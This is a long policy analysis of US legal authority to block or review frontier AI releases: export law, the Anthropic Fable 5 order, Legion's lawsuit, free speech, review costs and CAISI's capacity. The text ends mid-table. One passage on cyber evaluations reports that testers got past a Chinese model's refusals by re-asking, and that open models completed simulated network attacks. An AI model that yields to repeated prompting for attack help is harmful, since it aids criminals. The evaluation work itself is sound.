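No federal law gives officials a general power to stop a company from releasing an AI model. When the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic in June 2026, it used export law, which governs what Americans may send abroad or share with foreigners. That law probably lets the department keep a model's weights from foreigners. Lawyers disagree about whether the law also lets the department stop foreigners from using a model that stays on an American server, and the order ended before any court ruled on the question.

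### How Commerce can impose a licence on one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control products and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Under *Part 734*, the regulations cover almost every item in the United States, including software. But an item needs an export licence only if another rule requires one, usually because the item is on a control list or because of who will use it and for what.

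Before June, no such rule applied to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The Biden administration had written a rule that put model weights on the control list, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. A copy of the regulations current to 7 April 2026 still contained a provision on foreign-made weights, but Commerce does not appear to have relied on that provision in June.

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for particular exports. It takes effect at once, and officials don't have to consult the public first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one to cut off every foreign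 national.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two legal bases in the letter, and neither fits the order well. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Commerce used it to cut off people everywhere. Commerce could argue that Chinese intelligence officers can open accounts from other countries, but it did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

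The other is a section of the 2018 act on emerging technologies essential to national security. The text on the legal website FindLaw allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". That closely matches what Commerce did. However, the section covers technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler has said that other departments did not have to review the order. Commerce can also argue that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if officials had to wait for public comment. Critics can reply that Congress allowed interim controls only on technologies that have already been through the process.

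### Does a foreigner who prompts a model receive an export?

Even a valid licence requirement covers only exports and similar transfers. Suppose a French engineer working in Chicago on a visa asks Fable 5 to check some code, and the model, running on a server in Virginia, sends back an answer. Nothing has left the country, so Commerce has to rely on the rule about deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States. That rule applies only if someone "releases" technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person, broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

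BIS defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of either. The engineer sees the model's answer but not its weights, design or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, so giving the engineer a copy of an ordinary program in that form would not be a deemed export, and using a program remotely gives the engineer even less.

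Commerce could reply that people can copy a model by "distillation", asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But one engineer's question copies very little. Programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, and if that does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every prompt one.

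In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether the answers themselves could be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that showed the engineer how to build such software could therefore qualify as technology, and it would clearly have been released. This argument supports controls on dangerous answers. To stop all use, including help with a cover letter, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The two sides disagreed about this in June.

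If the engineer goes home to Paris and asks the same question, the answer does cross the border. Sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export. But Commerce's licence requirement applied to the model, which has not moved. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, whereas traditional export controls are based on the assumption that an item itself moves.

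In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's case. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if a jailbreak might give foreigners hacking abilities, it is safer to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. That may be sensible in an emergency, but it assumes that access is an export, which is the point in dispute.

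Commerce has a much stronger legal case for restricting the weights. Sending a copy to a company in Paris is an export in the ordinary sense, and giving one to a foreign employee in San Francisco is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export law, but warns that restricting them could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the vote was 369 to 22 on 12 January, five months before the Anthropic order. The bill then awaited action in the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips through the cloud, and IAPS's *Remote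 Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises the Senate version as too narrow even for that. The House vote suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover remote access. It does not prove them right, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It had built its product around Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction suspending it while the case proceeds. Anthropic did not join the suit. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop officials from doing the same to another company,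 "like OpenAI", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

No judge ruled on the claims. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. On 7 July, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had dropped the case. A future plaintiff could make the same arguments, but officials could again withdraw an order before a court ruled on them.

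Legion argued that the order exceeded both the 2018 act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. A provision known as the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the emergency law to restrict "informational materials" such as publications and films. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this as a limit that export regulations lack. But the section on emerging technologies, one of the provisions Commerce cited in June, also forbids controls on anything the amendment protects.

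It is uncertain whether a model's answers count as informational materials. In 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, largely because its users exchange such materials. Those rulings help Legion's argument, since people use Fable 5 to obtain text. But the Treasury has long interpreted the exclusion to cover only works that already exist at the time of the transaction, and a model generates its answer after the customer asks. The amendment also has an exception for some material controlled under older export law.

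Legion's broadest argument relied on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, courts expect Congress to have granted it clearly. Rasser calls the doctrine central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs, though only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. Officials had never used export law to withdraw a commercial AI model, and the House had just voted to extend that law to cover remote access, so Legion could reasonably argue that Congress had not yet granted the power.

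The government would answer that Congress expressly allowed notices to individual companies, and that courts should be more reluctant to apply the doctrine in national security cases, a view Justice Brett Kavanaugh took in a 2025 opinion. A single emergency order would probably be easier to defend than a permanent system in which every developer needed Commerce's approval.

A plaintiff would also struggle to get a court to review the evidence. People harmed by a federal agency normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from that law. ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under a similar exemption in an earlier export law as "final and unreviewable".

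Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency acted entirely outside its powers, though the latter rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese textile company challenging an export restriction had to show that Commerce violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. A judge might therefore agree with the argument in Harvard Law Review that prompting a model is probably not an export, but still refuse to overturn the order because the statute does not clearly settle the question.

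### The free-speech objection

Even a clear statute would have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", a rule or order that blocks speech before it is published. In the 1990s this protection conflicted with export law, because the government required licences to send strong encryption software abroad and treated posting it online as an export.

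Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the government required a license. In 1999 an appeals court panel in California held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline, and denied applicants a proper review in court. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again, so the opinion is not binding.

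In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court also accepted that the government may regulate code because of what it does when run, if the danger is real and the restriction is not much broader than necessary. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test.

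In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though its reporter had gathered the information from unclassified sources. The judge acted under the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress had specifically restricted information about nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

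These cases give only partial guidance on model weights. The Bernstein panel's reasoning concerned source code, which programmers can read, and the panel expressly left open whether it also covered object code. Weights resemble object code in that nobody can read ideas directly from a file of billions of numbers. Researchers do exchange weights to study and improve models, so a court might give weights some protection but still allow a narrow restriction on a file that anyone could use to mount attacks. A licensing system with no deadline and little court review would have the same faults the panel found in 1999.

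Export law is also poorly suited to stopping an open-weight release. The regulations generally exclude software that anyone can obtain and pass on. BIS wrote special rules for encryption software, under which posting it where people abroad can download it may count as an export, though a printed book containing the same source code is exempt. BIS would probably need a similar rule for open weights, which a developer could then challenge by citing the encryption cases.

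For a hosted service, the speech at issue is mostly the text that people send and receive. Courts have long recognised a right to receive information, so American customers could challenge a block even if a model has no rights of its own. Foreigners outside the country generally could not. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is still unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case against Character Technologies, declined to hold at that early stage that it did. A court that did treat it as speech would probably ask why officials cut off every use of Fable 5 when the dispute concerned one technique for finding software flaws.

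A law requiring a filter on dangerous outputs would burden much less speech than blocking a release, but it would single out certain subjects, and courts usually review such laws strictly. *Progressive* offers some support for a filter that blocks detailed instructions for weapons capable of mass killing. It offers weaker support for blocking information about software flaws, because defenders also need that information and it is often already public. It is a federal crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person plans to use it for certain crimes, but a developer serving millions of people seldom knows what any one user intends.

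### Other powers the president could try

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most likely legal basis for requiring companies to provide information. President Biden relied on it for the reporting duty in his 2023 order. The act lets the government collect information about industries important to national defence. While the reporting duty was in force, no court ruled on whether this power covers regular reports about AI. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

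The act also lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies fill defence orders first. An official could use these powers to get the military early access to a model, or perhaps to reserve computing power for security work. It would be a much bigger step to claim that the power to allocate a service includes keeping it from everyone else because it is dangerous. Congress wrote the act mainly to secure the supplies the country needs, and allowed control over the civilian distribution of materials only when they are scarce. Computing chips may be scarce, but a model's weights probably aren't, because a developer can copy them at almost no cost.

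The emergency economic powers would fit remote use better than export law does. The Treasury has already used them to ban certain cloud services for Russia. But a president would need a suitable emergency declaration and would have to deal with the exclusion for informational materials. The existing declaration on information technology mainly concerns foreign products entering the United States. Like export law, these powers depend on a foreign connection, so they would not stop an American company from selling a dangerous model to Americans.

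The government can also refuse to buy a company's products. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals court panel allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. The exclusion costs Anthropic business and may persuade other developers to cooperate, but Anthropic can still release its models to everyone else.

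### What would need a new law

Commerce could try to bring remote use under export law by changing its own definition of an export, and it would not have to consult the public first. But the 2018 act defines the term similarly, covering the movement of an item out of the country and the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. Commerce could argue that this list is not exhaustive, because the act uses the word "includes". The table gives the most likely position for each degree of oversight if Congress does nothing.

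| Degree | What officials can do without a new federal law | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | Probably require reports to the government | How much the Defense Production Act covers |
| Independent testing | Test models if developers agree | Whether that act could force a developer to give access |
| Notice with time to object | Perhaps require notice, but probably not a waiting period | Whether a reporting duty can cover future releases |
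| Power to block or withdraw | Stop transfers of unpublished weights to foreigners, and perhaps foreigners' remote use | Whether access to a model is an export |
| Prior licence | Require export licences from single companies, but not a licence for every release | How far courts would let Commerce extend its letters |

Commerce may also find it harder to take a model away from everyone a second time. In June, Anthropic shut out Americans only because it could not tell which users were foreign. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship and nationality. If it can verify these reliably, it could obey the same order and keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to use the model for an attack.

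## What would review cost in innovation and competition?

If every frontier model needed a review, the reviews would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Dean Ball and David Sacks, who both worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, are among the best-known critics of mandatory approval, but they disagree about how serious the danger is. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from late June 2026, Ball considered the fear of catastrophe legitimate and objected mainly that officials were holding models back without any standard for releasing them. He was due to join OpenAI shortly afterward. Sacks said there was "almost like a moral panic" around AI in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

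### What a 30-day delay costs

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, lists uses for better models, such as reading medical scans, discovering drugs and finding software flaws. It argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model could speed up work across the economy.

But people waiting for a new model can still use the last one, so during a review they lose only the improvement. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of capability, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 30-day wait leaves users about 1.2 points behind (14 × 30/365), roughly a seventh of the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures capability, not economic value, so a small gain could still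 matter a great deal if it made some task possible for the first time.

If every model waited 30 days for review, the public would get each one 30 days later. The delays would not add up as long as developers kept training the next model during each review, unless they needed revenue from the current model, or lessons from its users, to build it.

Ball is worried about revenue. Developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so each week of delay shortens that period. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, written for Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If a developer can charge a high price only until an open model matches its own, a 30-day review takes up about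 a quarter of that time. The loss looks smaller when measured in capability, since 1.2 points is 15 per cent of the average 8-point gap.

A quarter is close to the worst case for a 30-day review, because a rule that binds every American developer also delays rivals' next models and so gives each model longer at the top of the market. If the makers of open models learn partly by copying released models, they would start later too.

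Officials can avoid most of the delay by testing a model while the company is still testing it. Suppose the company's own tests take 45 days and the official review takes 30. If officials get the model on day 10, they finish on day 40 and add no delay. If they get it on day 30, they add 15 days, and if they start only when the company has finished, they add all 30. In general, the added delay is *A* + *R* − *T* days, or zero if that is negative, where *A* is the day officials get access, *R* the length of their review and *T* the length of the company's tests. But the company may change the model in the meantime, and officials would then have to repeat some tests on the final version.

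Open-ended reviews burden developers more than their average length suggests. Suppose nine reviews in ten take 13 days and the tenth takes six months. The average is still 30 days, but no developer can promise its customers a release date. The six-month review also sets its developer back 7 index points, nearly the whole gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A deadline removes the risk of such a long delay, but officials may then run out of time on the model that most needs study.

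Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a disaster is and how often a review would prevent one. The invented model used earlier has an expected harm of $5 billion (a 1 per cent chance of $500 billion). If having it 30 days earlier is worth $1 billion to its users and developer, a review that adds 30 days has to prevent one in five such disasters to pay for itself. A review that overlaps with the company's tests and adds five days has to prevent only one in thirty. If the chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $500 million, and a 30-day delay costs more than even a perfect review could save.

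### Uncertainty for customers and investors

Investors may care less about a month's delay than about whether a model will be released at all. After the White House asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the news "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Ball pointed out that companies were building data centres on the assumption that they could sell worldwide, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve 100 approved firms. He wrote that if investors stopped believing in that demand, the damage could spread to the power, battery and heavy-industry projects that depend on it.

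The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) applies the same objection to informal arrangements, which also leave developers unsure how much influence the government has over a release. The think tank prefers collaborative testing.

Supporters of a review law use much of the same evidence. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government already has a veto in practice, and that a law could make its use predictable, time-limited and open to public scrutiny. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Ball himself compares the situation to the cryptocurrency industry, where even committed libertarians came to prefer clear rules to unpredictable enforcement.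 The objection is therefore much weaker against a review with published criteria and a deadline than against an improvised or open-ended one.

Ball also predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. But the Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 on 30 June, and GPT-5.6 reportedly got clearance for a broad launch by 8 July, weeks before officials finished their framework. The improvised delays were shorter than he feared, though developers still did not know what officials would require of the next model.

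### Defenders without tools

An order that keeps a model from attackers can also keep it from people who repair software. Ball argues that frontier AI's defensive benefits come only with broad distribution, and that a short list of approved users will consist mostly of organisations that are already powerful. He also says developers improve their safeguards by watching how many people use a model. For example, a filter that blocks too many harmless requests is easier to correct once the public has used the model.

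Sexton's answer is to release models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the June executive order provides for something similar. Defenders who have the model during the review can use that time to repair their systems. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department's order took Mythos 5 away from its vetted users for two weeks, so defenders lost time as well.

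Early access for selected defenders works well for a month-long review. More users would probably add little at that stage, since Anthropic's first partners were already finding flaws faster than people could fix them. Early access works less well for a year-long restriction, because organisations left off the list, such as small hospitals, eventually need to examine their own systems. A developer also cannot learn from a few dozen large organisations how its safeguards will work for millions of people.

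### Losing customers to Chinese models

Sacks told Fox Business in June that an "FDA for AI" could lose the United States the race with China, because it was only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". He repeated the warning on 17 July, the day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote of American responses to AI, which included proposals for pre-approval. He wanted targeted safeguards instead. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September he was arguing that product liability should discipline developers. However, liability works poorly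 when the harm exceeds what a company can pay.

Rasser, who supports a review agency, shares the commercial worry. Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good, so every unpredictable pause gives companies and governments a reason to switch to them. He thinks widespread use matters at least as much for American competitiveness as having the best model. In late June, several of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, were already Chinese. But Axios linked their recent growth to customers trying to cut costs, and that pressure would continue without any review.

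A 30-day delay equals 11 to 16 per cent of a lead of six to nine months. The lead need not shrink by that much, because a review delays only the model's release. The developer can continue its research during those 30 days and use the model to build the next one. But it may lose customers to a Chinese company in the meantime, which would leave it less money for research.

The size of the lead also depends on the task. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The most serious result is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 for none. This differs from two evaluations, reported by Axios in June, that showed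 Chinese systems level with the best American ones in cybersecurity, but both the test and the Chinese model are newer. Two models may therefore seem similar to a customer who wants a website but very different to a security official. A review aimed at hacking ability could exempt many of the models that compete most closely with Chinese ones.

Sacks also wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules", but China is writing its own. On 16 October its government proposed requiring export licences for the weights of models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or rank among the world's best. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts K3 among four Chinese models that meet the parameter threshold, and explains that the controls protect intellectual property as well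 as state security.

The rules may not slow open-weight releases. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, notes that the commerce ministry has suggested automatic licences for open-source models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reported on 20 November that exporters already had to register but that the scope of the controls was unsettled. Beijing is evidently willing to restrict its AI companies, but American officials can't count on it to hold back the models that worry them.

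The United States can also protect its lead by limiting China's supply of chips. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the proposed threshold, and describes China as short of computing power. Sacks nonetheless vocally supported looser controls on chip exports to China, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, finds this hard to reconcile with Sacks's warnings about the race. On 19 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre in the world that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). These controls reduce chipmakers' sales, but they do not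 keep any model from American users.

### Do open-weight models make control futile?

American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its model's weights. Ball also expects that within 6 to 18 months, developers will need much less computing power to match today's models, including Mythos. If so, blocking an American release may seem pointless, because it would deprive law-abiding users of a model with safeguards even though attackers would soon download a comparable one that lacks them.

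UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The institute gave both kinds of model the same hacking tasks and looked for the closed model that each open one matched. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2, though UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

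Other estimates fall in a similar range. CAISI compared GLM-5.2's general abilities with those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

| Source | What it compares | Lag | 30 days as a share of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months | 25% |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months | 14 to 25% |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, general ability | About 6 months | 16% |
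| Sacks, on Fox Business | China and the United States | 6 to 9 months | 11 to 16% |

The true gap may be wider. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. A lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November, but UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match that model's unusually large advance in April. In July, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, which is about as many as Opus 4.6 and fewer than Mythos Preview's 22. But K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so an open model could already take over a small, weakly defended network.

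Four months is enough time to find many flaws and fix some of them, as Anthropic's first partners showed. Organisations that don't write software can install the fixes as they arrive, replace software that no longer gets them, and limit who can log in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged them to invest in basic protections and AI-assisted defence. Seven months would help more, particularly with equipment that a power or water company can rarely switch off. All of this depends on defenders having the stronger model, or fixes made with it, before attackers have an equivalent.

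Once attackers have such a model, they can use it cheaply. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at a simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable Chinese open model. V4-Pro sometimes refused to help with the short tasks, but the testers overcame this by asking again. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either, whereas the American models in the July comparison did so well partly because the testers had switched off their safeguards. A criminal may therefore find a weaker model more useful if the stronger one refuses to help. This makes the futility argument most convincing for attacks that open models can already carry out.

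For more advanced attacks, a restriction delays attackers, though probably by less than a year. Once an open model matches the one officials are holding back, the restriction no longer keeps the capability from attackers but still keeps a better-protected product from everyone else. Officials should therefore have to justify a block again after a few months or let it lapse. The argument that restrictions are futile also does not apply when a leading developer wants to publish its own weights, because that release would immediately end the lag between leading and open models. Exempting open-weight models from review would therefore deprive defenders of time they need.

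### Would review protect the largest companies?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Ten months later he attacked a plan for a body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicting "pure regulatory capture". Both remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is sympathetic to him. Out of Control explains that review would favour large companies because they can pay for lawyers and survive a delayed launch, while a start-up, a university laboratory or an open-source developer cannot.

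Fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If a review cost $10 million (an invented figure), that would be 2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1 per cent for one that earns $10 billion.

But Anthropic's proposed threshold of $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending would exempt nearly all start-ups and universities. They would gain an advantage, since they could release models without waiting for review. The objection would still apply to a company just above the threshold that competes with much larger ones.

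A threshold this high protects small companies, but it can miss a developer whose models matter for security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when the company released it. Yet according to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate it would not pass $500 million until 2028. A similar American company would escape review until then unless its research spending brought it in sooner. As training becomes cheaper, more such companies will appear, and if Congress lowers the threshold to include them, the entrenchment objection will become stronger again.

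Review could also hurt exempt companies indirectly. Many start-ups build products on open weights that larger developers publish, and they would not get a model's weights if officials blocked its release.

Sacks's comparison of review to a queue is reasonable if there are too few reviewers. He pointed out that the FDA, which approves drugs, and the FAA, which certifies aircraft, take years to review new products. Amodei, who wants AI regulation modelled on the FAA, says a drug typically takes seven to eight years, and Sexton concedes that frontier models come out every few months while agencies can take years to act. Covering only a few large developers would shorten the queue, but each of them produces many models. Ball would therefore regulate the company and its internal procedures more than each model.

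### What regulators cannot know about benefits

Even a regulator with excellent staff would struggle to weigh the benefits of a release. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that knowledge of what people need is scattered among them, so no central authority can collect it all. Ball makes a similar point about general-purpose technologies, whose uses people discover by trying them. An official who has counted the flaws a model finds in a test still cannot list the products that people would have built during a month's delay.

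Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma: people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic feared a detailed law would miss the real risks, so it supported disclosure rules first. By June 2026 he thought four risks were clear enough to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, officials could block a model only for one of these risks.

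Limiting the grounds this way means officials don't have to estimate a model's value to the economy. But an official who considers only danger will sometimes block a model whose benefits outweigh its risks. How much danger justifies a block is a judgement about values, which Congress can make in advance and revise. A company is poorly placed to make that judgement because it knows what customers pay but bears little of the harm its model could cause. Voters seem willing to accept some delay. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, though that figure does not show how much delay they would accept.

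Ball doubts that anyone yet knows enough to write a good safety standard, and thought that one written in June 2026 might be irrelevant by September. He would start by having government-licensed private auditors check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, and let better standards develop from that experience. This would probably delay releases less than a government review would. But Ball concedes that the auditors would at first hold companies to rules the companies wrote themselves.

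## Can a government judge these systems competently and fairly?

Even a good safety standard needs competent, honest reviewers. Without them, a government could pass a dangerous model, hold back a safe one or punish a company that officials dislike. The US government employs some capable testers, but their institute is small and lost two directors in 2026. That year a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, one of the developers whose models the government would review.

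### What CAISI and UK AISI can do

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

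CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would give it $20 million a year, and that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. IFP, a think tank that also considers the centre underfunded, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's. If both comparisons start from $10 million, UK AISI has roughly $60 million to $80 million a year.

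Besides its money problems, CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director has run CAISI alongside his main job since.

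In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about the reported instruction, and his office called for publication to resume. The instruction may not have covered everything, because CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 after the model's release in July. But in November the Associated Press still said the centre had stopped publishing its research.

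The reports developers publish with their models give some idea of what each institute has contributed. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since developers choose what to include and CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Transformer also describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions.

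Both institutes need the developer's consent to test a closed model, though not an open-weight one such as K3. Neither has regulatory powers, but UK AISI seems to have more influence in its own government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

CAISI's influence on the June shutdown of Fable 5 is disputed. Kessler, the export-control chief, told Congress that the order followed CAISI's evaluation. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its results had little effect on a decision shaped by presidential advisers and business leaders. Both accounts could be true if officials used the evaluation to justify a decision they had largely made for other reasons, which a larger testing budget would not prevent.

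### How many reviews could CAISI handle?

Suppose five developers each release a covered model every two months, which makes 30 models a year. If each review takes 30 days, an average of about 2.5 reviews would be under way at once (30 × 30 ÷ 365). The timing would be uneven, and if all five developers released models in the same month, CAISI would have to run five reviews at once.

NIST's page does not give CAISI's headcount, but the budget limits it. If each employee costs $300,000 a year including overheads (also an assumed figure), $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves nothing for computing. With teams of ten, reviews would occupy 25 of them. The other eight would have to write standards, study Chinese models and respond to reports of new jailbreaks. In a month with five reviews, CAISI would need 50 reviewers.

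The number of staff needed depends heavily on how thorough a review has to be. If a team of five spent 13 days on each review, the reviews would occupy only about five people on average. CAISI could therefore probably check all 30 covered models quickly or examine a few closely, but it could not examine them all closely.

| Budget | Annual amount | Amount per review |
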